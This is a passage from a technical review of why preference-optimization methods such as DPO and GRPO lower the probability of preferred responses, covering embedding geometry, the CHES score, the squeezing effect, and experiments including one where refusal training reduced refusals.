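where $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the probabilities of the chosen and rejected tokens, and $\bar{w}$ is the average unembedding, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The first term is the effect of changing the final matrix, and it is never negative. The second is the effect of changing the hidden embedding, which training moves in the direction $w_c - w_r$. This term can be negative, and two things make it more so: a large inner product between $w_c$ and $w_r$, and other likely tokens whose unembeddings point along $w_c - w_r$.

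If the hidden embedding stays fixed, only the first term remains and the chosen token cannot lose probability. Yuan and colleagues reach the same conclusion when training changes only the model's last layer. So in both analyses, a chosen one-token answer can lose probability only if training changes how the model represents the prompt.

A second theorem covers the other tokens. The log-probability of any token $z$ outside the pair changes in proportion to $\langle w_z, w_c - w_r\rangle$, plus an amount that is the same for all such tokens. Consider a vocabulary of three words with two-dimensional unembeddings, in which the first coordinate separates negative words from positive ones:

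| Token | Unembedding | Starting probability | Rate of change of log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (−2, 1) | 0.42 | −0.6 |
| Never (rejected) | (−3, 0) | 0.16 | −4.6 |
| Yes | (2, 1) | 0.42 | +2.4 |

The hidden embedding is $(0, 1)$, and $w_c - w_r$ is $(1, 1)$. "No" and "Never" are both negative words, so subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" cancels most of what they share. The remaining vector points towards "Yes", so training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" makes it more likely to answer "Yes".

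Unembeddings in real models have thousands of dimensions, but Razin and colleagues found the same kind of geometry in their one-token experiments. For every model and pair of tokens they report, the part of $w_c - w_r$ perpendicular to $w_c$ was longer than the part along it. Training therefore moved the hidden embedding mostly in directions unrelated to the chosen token.

### From single tokens to the CHES score

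A whole response has a hidden embedding at every position, and Razin and colleagues prove that the change in the chosen response's log-probability also depends on inner products between these embeddings. Similarity between the chosen and rejected responses' embeddings usually pushes the chosen response down, while similarity among the chosen response's own embeddings usually pushes it up. Each inner product is multiplied by a coefficient between −2 and 2 that measures how alike the model's prediction errors are at the two positions.

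Across three models and two datasets, over 69% of these coefficients were positive on average. Razin and colleagues set all of them to one, which gives the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r\rangle - \|H_c\|^2$$

$H_c$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and $H_r$ is the same sum for the rejected response. The first term, $H_c \cdot H_r$, is large when the two sums are long and point the same way. It represents the downward push that reaches the chosen response. The second term subtracts $\|H_c\|^2$, the chosen response's similarity to itself, which represents the upward push. This is the gradient entanglement condition with summed embeddings in place of gradients. If $H_c = (1, 0)$ and $H_r = (2, 1)$, the score is $2 - 1 = 1$.

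A higher score predicts a larger fall, but the score doesn't measure similarity alone. Two identical responses have a score of zero, and training on them would change nothing because the two pushes would cancel. The score is highest when $H_r$ points the same way as $H_c$ and is longer.

### Does the score predict the fall?

Razin and colleagues tested the CHES score on UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm with OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. For each model and dataset, they ranked the pairs by score and took five subsets of 512 pairs, from the bottom and top of the ranking and around the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They then trained a separate copy of the model on each subset for one epoch of DPO and measured the average change in the chosen responses' log-probability.

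On UltraFeedback, the chosen responses lost more log-probability in subsets with higher scores, without exception in all three models. In the lowest-scoring subsets, they gained log-probability. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm and with IPO in place of DPO.

They repeated the procedure with two simpler measures, length-adjusted edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other) and the inner product of the two responses' last hidden embeddings. Neither predicted the fall in the chosen responses' log-probability, which rose in nearly every subset selected with these measures and fell only slightly in the rest.

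A perfect ranking in three models is strong evidence that the score picks out the pairs that cause displacement, at least over a short run (512 pairs in batches of 32 make only 16 updates). But the score is closely tied to length. The rejected response is often the longer one in high-scoring pairs and the shorter one in low-scoring pairs. This is because hidden embeddings of different responses nearly always have positive inner products (over 99% of them in Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so each extra token in the rejected response tends to raise the score. If every hidden embedding were the same vector of length one, the score would depend only on the lengths of the responses and equal $n_c(n_r - n_c)$, where $n_c$ and $n_r$ are the numbers of tokens in the chosen and rejected responses.

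The comparison did not include length as a predictor, so we can't tell how much of the score's success token count alone would reproduce. Length probably doesn't explain all of it, because in a later safety experiment a version of the score that divides out length still ranked pairs of two refusals above pairs of a refusal and a harmful answer, as a measure of similarity should.

### A few tokens account for much of the fall

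A fall of 50 in a response's log-probability could come from small losses at every token or from large losses at a few. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) examined how individual tokens' log-probabilities changed after training on UltraFeedback. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DPO changed most tokens' log-probabilities by less than 2.5, but the token that fell most in a response typically lost about 10.

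Their figures for two other models allow a rough estimate of how concentrated the fall is. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, 4.9% of tokens lost more than 2 units of log-probability, and these tokens account for about 68% of the net fall. In OLMo-7B-SFT, 1.8% of tokens also account for about 68%. The tokens that fell most will always account for a disproportionate share, but if Mistral's changes had followed a bell curve with the same average and spread, the lowest 4.9% would have accounted for only about 40%, so the real distribution has a much heavier tail.

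Many of these outliers carry little meaning. Full stops, line breaks, commas and "the" were among the most common in Mistral, and line breaks were the most common in OLMo. Im and colleagues suggest that unlikely tokens are affected most because the gradient of $\log p$ is the gradient of $p$ divided by $p$, which can be very large when $p$ is tiny. They argue that this helps explain why DPO can improve a model's answers while making the chosen responses less likely, because most of the response is barely affected and the model would seldom have produced the affected tokens anyway.

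They attribute displacement to the fact that the loss ignores the total probability of the two responses, and they add a penalty to hold that total steady:

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar{p}_c + \bar{p}_r}{\bar{p}_c^{\,\text{ref}} + \bar{p}_r^{\,\text{ref}}}\right)^2$$

Here $\bar{p}$ is a response's probability adjusted for length (the geometric mean of its token probabilities), and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. When the total has dropped, the penalty pushes the probabilities of all the tokens in both responses back up, and unlikely tokens tend to dominate its gradient. With DPO on Llama, the penalty worked as intended, keeping the chosen responses close to their original log-probability throughout training and making the worst losses much smaller.

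The other two models do not fit this account. In Mistral, the average change per token was −0.30 under DPO and −0.48 with the penalty. In OLMo, it was −0.16 and −0.38. Adding the penalty to SimPO slightly reduced the average fall in both models. The penalised DPO runs used about three times the learning rate and a much larger $\beta$ than the plain DPO runs, because Im and colleagues tuned each method separately for answer quality. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the penalty's effect on the probabilities.

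Answer quality still improved. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with GPT-4's, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 21.7% to 25.0% for Llama, from 23.7% to 25.5% for Mistral and from 9.0% to 9.9% for OLMo. DPO lowered average scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests by 1.6 to 3.3 points, and the penalised version scored higher than DPO on these tests in all three models. Mistral and OLMo improved even though their tokens lost more log-probability on average, so a smaller fall cannot explain their gains. Length adjustment alone does not explain the gains either, because removing the penalty while keeping the adjustment reduced win rates by 0.7 to 1.9 points.

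### The older explanations

Before these analyses, researchers had attributed the drop in the chosen response's probability to limited model capacity, large numbers of training pairs, and pairs with nearly identical texts. Razin and colleagues showed that none of these is necessary. In their one-token experiments, described in the previous section, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a single prompt still became less likely to produce the chosen token, even when the two answers were as different as "Yes" and "No".

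Those experiments are weaker evidence than they appear, because each reported fall is the largest drop between any two training steps. The "before" values in the earlier table are therefore not always the values at the start of training. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" rose by 0.87 on average within five steps, then lost most of that gain. The loss kept improving while the probability of "Yes" fell, so the mechanism is real, but after 100 steps that probability was still 0.18 higher than before training.

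Training on many pairs isn't necessary for the chosen response to fall, but it can make the fall worse. Razin and colleagues extended their one-token analysis to many prompts and found two ways in which another pair can push a chosen token down. Both assume that the prompts' hidden embeddings have a positive inner product, which held for every pair of prompts tested. The first is a contradiction, where the token chosen for one prompt is rejected for another. The second can happen without a contradiction. Suppose one pair prefers "Yes" to "No" and another, for a different prompt, prefers "Sure" to "Maybe". If the model already gives "Sure" a higher probability than "Maybe" on the first prompt, training on the second pair lowers the probability of "Yes" on the first prompt. This agrees with Tajwar and colleagues' toy problem, where chosen responses fell only once there were enough prompts.

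The evidence on capacity is weaker. The one-prompt result shows that a large model can be affected, but it doesn't show whether a larger model would be affected less on the same data.

Pushing down one of two near-identical texts can lower the other's probability, as the sentiment experiment showed, but edit distance predicts this poorly in ordinary datasets. Two answers can share few words and still have similar embeddings, and if they differ only in the last word, no shared words follow the difference that could lose probability. Later work still mostly explains the fall by similarity, but measures it using the model rather than the text alone. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still links displacement to pairs that are similar by model-dependent measures. Im and colleagues object that no existing explanation covers both losses that use a reference model and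 losses that don't. Gradient entanglement does cover both, since a reference model changes only the weight of the two pushes, but it doesn't explain why the gradients of a particular pair overlap as much as they do.

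## Where does the lost probability go?

When the chosen and rejected responses both become less likely, some other text has to become more likely. Whether that does any harm depends on what the other text is. The softmax function partly determines which text gains. If training pushes down a token that is already unlikely, most of the gain in probability goes to the token that was already most likely. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

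### The squeezing effect

Take a single position in a response, and leave the chosen response aside for the moment. To make a token $r$ less likely, training moves the logits in the direction that lowers $\log p_r$ fastest. With a step of size $\eta$, the changes are

$$\Delta z_r = -\eta\,(1 - p_r), \qquad \Delta z_i = \eta\, p_i \;\text{ for every other token } i$$

Each step lowers the unwanted token's logit and raises the logit of every other token in proportion to its own current probability. For any two of these other tokens, $i$ and $j$, the step multiplies the ratio $p_i/p_j$ by $e^{\eta(p_i - p_j)}$, so the more likely token becomes even more likely relative to the other.

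Suppose there are four options with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and the step size is $\eta = 1$. This is far larger than any step in real fine-tuning, but it makes the effect easy to see.

| Option | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

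Pushing down D raises the logits of A, B and C by 0.70, 0.20 and 0.09, and lowers D's by 0.99. Softmax multiplies each probability by $e$ to the power of its logit's change, then divides by the sum of the results, 1.76. A's multiplier is 2.01, which is more than 1.76, so its probability rises. B's and C's multipliers are only 1.22 and 1.09, so their probabilities fall even though their logits went up.

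D had little probability to lose, so it fell by only 0.008. B and C, which training never targeted, lost 0.095 together, which accounts for more than 90% of A's gain. Two more steps of the same size would raise A to 0.95 and lower B to 0.04.

Pushing down A does the reverse. Its logit falls by only 0.30, every other option gains, and the distribution becomes flatter.

For small steps, there is a simple test of which tokens gain. A token $i$ other than $r$ becomes more likely if

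$$p_i + p_r > \sum_j p_j^2$$

The sum on the right measures how concentrated the distribution is. It is close to 1 when one token has nearly all the probability, and very small when many tokens share it equally. In the example it is 0.54. If D is the unwanted option, only A passes the test. If A is the unwanted option, all the others pass, because A's probability of 0.70 already exceeds 0.54.

Ren and Sutherland prove that, for any starting distribution, pushing down a token lowers its probability and raises that of the most likely other token. What happens to the rest depends on the shape of the distribution. In their simulation with 50 options, a few were likely and most were very unlikely. Pushing down the most likely option moved its probability to the other likely ones and left the rest almost unchanged. Pushing down an option with a probability of about 0.00001 raised the most likely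 option and greatly lowered the other likely ones. The pattern was clearer with 1,000 options, possibly because the effective step was larger. Language models usually choose among more than 50,000 tokens.

Softmax does not weaken the downward push on an unwanted token as the token becomes rarer. In SFT, the upward push on a token's logit is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so it fades as the token becomes likely. A downward push is scaled by the same factor, which approaches its maximum as the token becomes unlikely. In DPO, the downward push fades only because the weight $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$ shrinks as the margin $m$ grows.

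### Where the two pushes cancel

The calculation changes once the chosen response is included. Suppose the chosen token $c$ and the rejected token $r$ follow exactly the same text, as they do when both answers are one token long. The upward push on $c$ lowers every other logit in proportion to its token's probability, and the downward push on $r$ raises it by the same amount. These effects cancel, leaving

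$$\Delta z_c = \eta, \qquad \Delta z_r = -\eta, \qquad \Delta z_i = 0 \;\text{ for every other token } i$$

If B is the chosen option in the example and D the rejected one, the probabilities become 0.52, 0.41, 0.07 and 0.003. B's probability doubles and that of A, the most likely option, falls, so there is no squeezing.

Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation but argue that squeezing still dominates when the two contexts are dissimilar, as they usually are once the responses have diverged. After that point, each token of the rejected response follows text that does not occur in the chosen one, so no upward push acts in exactly the same context. They leave the interaction between the two pushes to future work.

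The proof also assumes that training changes only the final matrix and leaves the hidden embeddings fixed. It shows what one downward push does to the probabilities at one position. Experiments are needed to determine whether this describes DPO on a real model.

### The greedy-response experiment

The main evidence comes from Ren and Sutherland's DPO runs on small Pythia and Qwen1.5 models, described earlier, in which both the chosen and rejected responses lost log-probability. To find out where the probability went, they also tracked texts that weren't used in training.

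DPO's pushes on chosen and rejected responses spread to similar text. Ren and Sutherland report that rejected responses lost log-probability faster than ChatGPT's rephrasings of them, which lost it faster than rephrasings of chosen responses. Answers to unrelated questions, random English sentences and shuffled words also became less likely, so the lost probability did not go to any of these texts.

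The exception was the greedy response, whose average log-probability rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. This was faster than the log-probability of the chosen responses had risen during SFT.

The name is slightly misleading, because the models did not write these responses. At each position in the chosen response, Ren and Sutherland gave the model the prompt and the chosen response up to that point, and recorded the log-probability of the most likely next token. For example, if the chosen response begins "You could try baking soda", the model's top choice after "You could" might be "use". The log-probability of "use" goes into the total, but the model makes its next prediction from "You could try".

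The recorded tokens therefore need not form a sentence, and the top token at a given position can change during training. The rise measures how much more concentrated the model's predictions became along the chosen text. If the text were 100 tokens long, a rise from −113 to −63 would mean that the typical probability of the top token rose from 0.32 to 0.53.

A response with a log-probability of −130 has a probability of about $10^{-57}$, so losing all of it would free almost no probability for other responses. The question of where the probability went therefore only makes sense one token at a time. Squeezing makes a token in the chosen response more likely if it was already the model's top token at that position, and less likely if it was less expected. A response can therefore lose a lot of probability in total while many of its tokens gain. That would fit Im and colleagues' finding that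 a small share of tokens accounts for most of the fall.

Whether a shift towards the top tokens is harmful depends on how good those tokens were to begin with. Ren and Sutherland point out that the top tokens reflect what was most probable before DPO, so they do not necessarily form a preferred response. They suggest that this may be why some models start repeating phrases after preference training. If the most probable continuation was already good, the same shift could improve the model's answers.

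Two further results fit the squeezing account. Longer SFT, which makes predictions more concentrated and rejected responses less likely, made the later fall worse. Training on both responses during SFT made the rejected ones more likely before DPO began, and the greedy tokens then rose more slowly. Both changes affect more than the strength of squeezing, so the results support the explanation without isolating squeezing as the cause. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis that extends this work, Ren (2025) describes the experiments as limited to medium-sized datasets and models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

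### The claim that probability disperses

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) argue instead, in *3D-Properties*, that as the chosen and rejected responses both become less likely, the lost probability spreads randomly over responses that are not in the preference data.

Their argument starts from the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the two probabilities, $\pi_c$ for the chosen response and $\pi_r$ for the rejected one:

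$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_r} \Big/ \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_c} = -\frac{\pi_c}{\pi_r}$$

As the rejected response becomes rarer, this ratio grows without limit. For $\beta$ below 1, the gradient for the rejected response goes to infinity and the gradient for the chosen one goes to zero. Yan and colleagues conclude that DPO gradually stops steering the chosen response and only suppresses the rejected one. The two responses usually share many tokens, so the chosen one's probability is likely to fall as well, and the probability they both lose then has to go to other responses.

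The imbalance is less severe than the formula suggests, because training changes a response's probability only indirectly, by adjusting the model's parameters. A small absolute change in a tiny probability is a large change in its logarithm, and the upward and downward pushes on log-probabilities always have equal weight. Yan and colleagues similarly find in their appendix that the gradients for individual tokens' logits are of the same scale in both responses, but they maintain that the imbalance still matters for whole responses.

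They measured the dispersal itself only in a toy model, a small neural network that assigns probabilities to ten possible responses for each of four prompts. Four of the responses were chosen, four were rejected, and two never appeared in the training pairs. The chosen and rejected responses each began with a probability of 0.12, which left 0.04 for the two unseen ones together. At first the chosen responses gained probability and the rejected ones lost it. Later the chosen responses lost probability too, and the unseen ones gained it.

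This outcome is weak evidence of where probability goes in a language model, because the toy model has only ten responses. If the eight in the training data lose probability, the other two must gain it, whatever the mechanism. Yan and colleagues also plot the average of those two, so readers can't tell whether the probability spread evenly or shifted towards one of them. They varied the starting probabilities too, using 0.12 to imitate responses sampled from the model itself and 0.02 to imitate responses from elsewhere. Dispersal was mildest when both the chosen and rejected responses started at 0.12. They describe the toy model as amplifying effects that are weaker and harder to see in real models, partly because it is trained on the same pairs hundreds of times.

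On real models, they tracked only the chosen and rejected responses. They trained Baichuan2-13B and Baichuan2-33B for one epoch on pairs of solutions to mathematics problems. The solutions came from the 33B model, the dataset, and a weaker 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table gives the change in average log-probability per token.

| Source of chosen response | Source of rejected response | 13B: chosen | 13B: rejected | 33B: chosen | 33B: rejected |
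|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | −0.050 | −0.059 | −0.003 | −0.004 |
| Dataset | Baichuan2-33B | +0.051 | −0.306 | +0.158 | −0.073 |
| Baichuan2-33B | Qwen | +0.068 | −0.174 | +0.002 | −0.313 |
| Dataset | Qwen | +0.085 | −0.116 | +0.057 | −0.078 |

The rejected responses always lost log-probability. In both models, the chosen responses gained it in three of the four set-ups and lost it only when both responses came from Baichuan2-33B, the set-up that also gave the best scores on the mathematics test. Dispersal is supposed to follow a fall in the probability of both responses, but in most of these runs they did not both fall on average.

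Dispersal and squeezing are partly compatible. A model's most likely continuation of a prompt is usually not in the preference dataset, so probability squeezed into it also goes to an unseen response. The two accounts differ on whether the gain is scattered or concentrated. The rise of the top tokens in Ren and Sutherland's experiment is evidence for concentration in real models. The only evidence for random scattering comes from a toy model in which the two outcomes could not have been told apart.

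### Following each push through a whole run

The squeezing calculation describes a single downward push, but a DPO run has many steps, and each also includes an upward push. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* that extending the one-step account to the whole run can be misleading. They note that tracking log-probabilities, as Ren and Sutherland did, shows only the combined effect of the two pushes.

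To separate them, Wang and colleagues developed a method they call endpoint probing. They train a model to the end, have it answer a set of held-out prompts, and treat these answers as the endpoints of training. They then go back to earlier checkpoints and estimate whether the next training step would make the endpoints more or less likely. The score for a loss $\mathcal{L}$ is

$$\delta = \langle \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{end}},\; \nabla \mathcal{L} \rangle$$

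where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$ is the average negative log-probability of the endpoints. A positive score means that the step moves the model towards its final answers. Because gradients add up, the score of the DPO loss is the sum of a score for its upward push and a score for its downward push. The method relies on the small-step approximation, which worked well here: across checkpoints, the scores matched the exact effect of a single step almost perfectly.

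Wang and colleagues first applied it to negative preference optimization (NPO), a method that uses only downward pushes to make a model forget selected material. With Llama 3.2 models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, the score was positive at every checkpoint they examined, so the pushes steadily moved the models towards their final answers. This agrees with the squeezing account but supports it only weakly, because nothing else in the NPO loss could have produced those answers.

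DPO gave a more complicated picture. They trained Pythia-2.8B on UltraFeedback after an SFT phase and probed it with two sets of prompts:

- **Held-out UltraFeedback prompts.** The upward push did most of the work of moving the model towards its final answers. The downward push had no clear effect of this kind.
- **Prompts about helpfulness from HH-RLHF, which DPO had not used.** Early in training, the upward push moved the model towards its final answers and the downward push moved it away. Later they swapped roles.

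Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar change of roles on the second kind of prompt.

A push away from the final answers is not necessarily harmful. The model's win rate dropped when Wang and colleagues removed the downward push early in training, and also when they removed the upward push late in training. They interpret this as evidence that each push restrains the other while the other dominates. In the reinforcement learning methods PPO and GRPO, the downward push worked against the final answers throughout training.

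These results are compatible with the rise in the greedy-response curve because the two studies measured different things. Ren and Sutherland tracked the model's top tokens along the chosen text for training prompts and recorded the combined effect of both pushes. Wang and colleagues tracked complete answers to new prompts and recorded the effect of each push separately.

The findings conflict on why the top tokens gain probability. If squeezing by the downward push were the main influence on a DPO-trained model's answers, that push should have moved Pythia towards its final answers to UltraFeedback prompts, but it did not clearly do so. Some of the top tokens' gain may therefore come from the upward push, which also raises the probability of text similar to the chosen responses.

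However, endpoint probing cannot rule out squeezing at individual steps. A downward push moves probability to whichever answer is most likely at that moment. If the model later favours a different answer, the early push gets a negative score because it raised the earlier favourite, even though squeezing occurred as the formula predicts. The probing results are better evidence that squeezing lacks a stable target over a DPO run than that it does not happen.

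### When the opposite answer gains

The clearest cases of probability moving to undesirable answers come from Razin and colleagues' one-token experiments. The model had to answer "Yes", "No" or something similar, so it was easy to see which answers gained probability.

When the two answers in a pair had opposite meanings, the gains went mostly to harmless variants of the chosen word. When the two answers had similar meanings, some of the gains went to the other side:

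- OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", and the notable gainers included "Yes" and two variants of it.
- Gemma-2B learned the same preference, and "yes" and "Yeah" gained.
- Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained.

Harmless variants gained in all three cases too, such as "No" with a space in front.

The embeddings explain these results. As the previous section showed, the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never" can point towards "Yes". The squeezing effect does not explain them, because it would have favoured "No", which was by far the most likely answer in OLMo-1B before its probability fell. The two pushes on the other logits also cancel in the way described above, because both answers directly follow the same prompt.

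At least two separate causes thus determine where the probability goes. The geometry of the embeddings matters even at the first token, where the softmax effects of the two pushes cancel. Squeezing can only occur after the two responses have diverged. In a long response both can operate at once, and it is hard to predict what will gain probability. Razin and colleagues derived a formula for the change in any response's log-probability, based on how its hidden embeddings align with those of the chosen and rejected responses. But they say it is difficult to derive from this a general description of which kinds of responses gain, or to predict whether those responses will be harmless.

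### Training to refuse that produced fewer refusals

They therefore turned to the task of refusing unsafe requests, where responses are long but still easy to sort into good and bad. They used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose developers had already trained them to refuse many such requests. This is a realistic starting point, since developers often run several rounds of preference training on the same model.

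The unsafe prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark for measuring refusals. For each prompt, Razin and colleagues sampled two responses from the model they were about to train. An automatic judge labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. If the pair contained one of each, the refusal became the chosen response. If both were the same kind, PairRM, a general-purpose reward model, picked the better one. The researchers trained each model with DPO on 85% of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

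The models already refused most of the training prompts (74.4% for Llama and 80.5% for Gemma), so more than 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals. If every response were an independent draw at those rates, two refusals would come up for only about 55% of prompts with Llama and 65% with Gemma. The higher share suggests that the models refuse some prompts almost every time and others much less often.

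DPO lowered the loss as intended, but the models refused far less often afterwards:

| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the drops on the test prompts were similar. Llama answered about a quarter of the unsafe requests before training and two thirds afterward. For some prompts, the model had refused twice when the researchers built the dataset, but complied after training. The trade-off between safety and helpfulness that often occurs in safety training can't explain this result, because nothing in the training was meant to make the models more helpful.

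Razin and colleagues see this as a large-scale version of "No" against "Never". When both responses in a pair are refusals, the model learns only to favour one way of refusing over the other, not whether to refuse. Because the two are so alike, pushing down the rejected refusal also pushes down the chosen one. The chosen responses did lose log-probability. Breaking ties at random led to similar results, so it made little difference which refusal was chosen.

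The worked example suggests a second reason for the drop. The model had sampled the rejected refusals itself, and it refused most of the time, so many of the downward pushes were probably on likely tokens. Pushing down a likely option flattens the distribution and raises the alternatives, and the main alternative to refusing is complying. The upward push on the chosen refusal works against this, so the example shows that softmax permits such a shift but not how much of the drop the shift caused.

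The lost probability does not always go to the opposite of what training pushed down, and one result does not fit the comparison with "No" and "Never". Razin and colleagues also trained the models separately on pairs of two refusals and on pairs of two non-refusals, and refusal rates dropped in both cases. If pushing down one of two similar answers favoured the opposite answer, training on pairs of non-refusals should have produced more refusals. However, these pairs also push one non-refusal up, which may be enough to outweigh that effect.

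### Three ways to avoid the drop

Razin and colleagues compared three changes to the training, and all of them prevented the drop in refusals.

The first was to filter the data with the CHES score from the previous section, which measures how similar two responses' hidden embeddings are. They used a version that adjusts for length and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that the chosen responses lost probability again and refusals dropped. Mixed pairs, which contrast a refusal with an answer to the unsafe request, tended to have lower scores, so the filter favoured them.

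Another option was to keep all the pairs and add an SFT term to the DPO loss, which directly raises the log-probability of the chosen response. This also prevented the drop, but filtering increased refusals more. The SFT term counteracts the fall without changing what the model learns from the pairs, most of which still compared two refusals.

Finally, they replaced the models' own responses with responses from SORRY-Bench, which were written by a varied set of models, some without safety training, and labelled by human raters. With these pairs, the chosen responses gained log-probability and the models did not become less likely to refuse. The DPO loss was the same as in the failed runs, so the failure required both that loss and pairs that were too similar.

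The experiment is strong evidence that displacement can do real damage, but it provides little evidence of how often that happens. It tested two fairly small models on one benchmark, and an automatic judge decided which training responses counted as refusals. All the training prompts were unsafe, and the models already refused most of them, so pairs of near-identical responses were unusually common. Developers normally mix such prompts with many others. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has worked well for general instruction following, and they take this to suggest that displacement is often harmless there. The risk is greatest when a model already behaves as intended most of the time and developers sample both responses from it, because a large share of the pairs will then contain two versions of the behaviour they want to keep.

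## Is it different when the model learns from its own samples?

Most of the evidence so far comes from DPO on pairs that developers collected before training began. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from new responses it writes throughout training, so training stops pushing down a response once the model stops giving it. But lowering the probability of one response still lowers the probability of similar ones. There is also a new problem, because training can't directly raise the probability of a correct answer that the model no longer samples.

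### How GRPO works

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in 2024. Developers mostly use it on problems whose answers a program can check. One training step goes like this:

1. The model samples a group of responses to the same prompt, often 8 or 16.
2. A checker scores each response, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Each response gets an advantage, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
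4. Training raises the log-probability of every token in the responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of every token in the others, in proportion to the advantage.

The model then samples new responses, and the process repeats. For response $i$ with score $r_i$, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose two of eight responses are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If six are correct, each correct response has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so the rarer outcome gets the stronger push per response. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect on the model.

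Most versions also limit how far one batch of samples can change a token's probability, and some add a KL penalty. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older algorithm common in RLHF, has similar limits but uses a second network to estimate a separate advantage for each token.

GRPO is closer to DPO than it looks. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* that when responses are scored 0 or 1, GRPO amounts to a weighted comparison between the correct and incorrect responses in a group. GRPO therefore still has a negative gradient, but it acts on incorrect responses that the model sampled itself.

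### Why the downward push fades

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) explain in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* what goes wrong when a simple reinforcement learning method uses a fixed dataset. If good responses score +1 and bad ones −1, the method maximises

$$\sum_{\text{good } y} \mu(y)\log\pi(y) \;-\; \sum_{\text{bad } y} \mu(y)\log\pi(y)$$

where $\mu(y)$ is the frequency of response $y$ in the data and $\pi(y)$ is its probability under the current model. The first sum can never exceed zero. The second part has no upper limit, because $\log\pi(y)$ falls without end as a bad response's probability approaches zero. Training can keep improving this objective by making a single bad response ever rarer, until the model degenerates.

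When the model samples its own responses, a response $y$ appears with frequency $\pi(y)$ instead of $\mu(y)$. A response with a probability of one in a million appears about once in a million samples, so training almost stops pushing it down.

The same holds for a single token with probability $p$. A downward push lowers the token's logit with strength $1 - p$. If $p = 0.01$ and the token is in a fixed dataset, the push has strength 0.99 on every pass. If the model must sample the token first, the push happens only 1% of the time, so its average strength is $p(1-p)$, or about 0.01.

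Le Roux and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As the model moved away from the one that had generated the data, the simple method's accuracy dropped substantially and PPO stopped improving. DPO, whose pushes weaken as the margin grows, did better than both, and their own method, TOPR, did best. TOPR differs from the simple method only in multiplying each downward push by $\pi(y)/\mu(y)$, capped at 1, so that the push fades on fixed data much as it would with fresh samples. This is good evidence that much of the simple method's damage came from downward pushes that did not fade.

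Sampling also helps limit the squeezing effect. The effect comes from pushing down unlikely outputs, and a response the model has just sampled tends to be likely under the model. Ren offers this as one reason DPO often works better on freshly sampled pairs.

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested a token-level version of this idea in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They strengthened or weakened the penalty on selected tokens in wrong answers and tracked entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens. Stronger penalties on the most likely 20% of tokens kept entropy higher, while stronger penalties on the least likely 20% reduced it. The four-option example in the previous section showed the same pattern.

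The protection is weaker for tokens than for whole responses. A sampled answer of several thousand tokens will contain some unlikely ones, and if the answer is wrong, GRPO pushes all of them down. Le Roux and colleagues also point out that training is rarely fully on-policy in practice, for example because many systems generate samples while the model is being updated, so the samples come from a slightly older version.

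### Training only on mistakes

If lowering the probability of sampled errors spreads probability to reasonable alternatives, a model might improve even if training never directly raises the probability of correct responses. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, sampling eight responses per problem. One version learned only from its correct responses and another only from its wrong ones.

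They then sampled 256 answers to each test problem to calculate pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 also depends on how varied the answers are, because repeating nearly the same wrong answer doesn't solve any more problems.

| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 | AMC23 pass@1 | AMC23 pass@256 |
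|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
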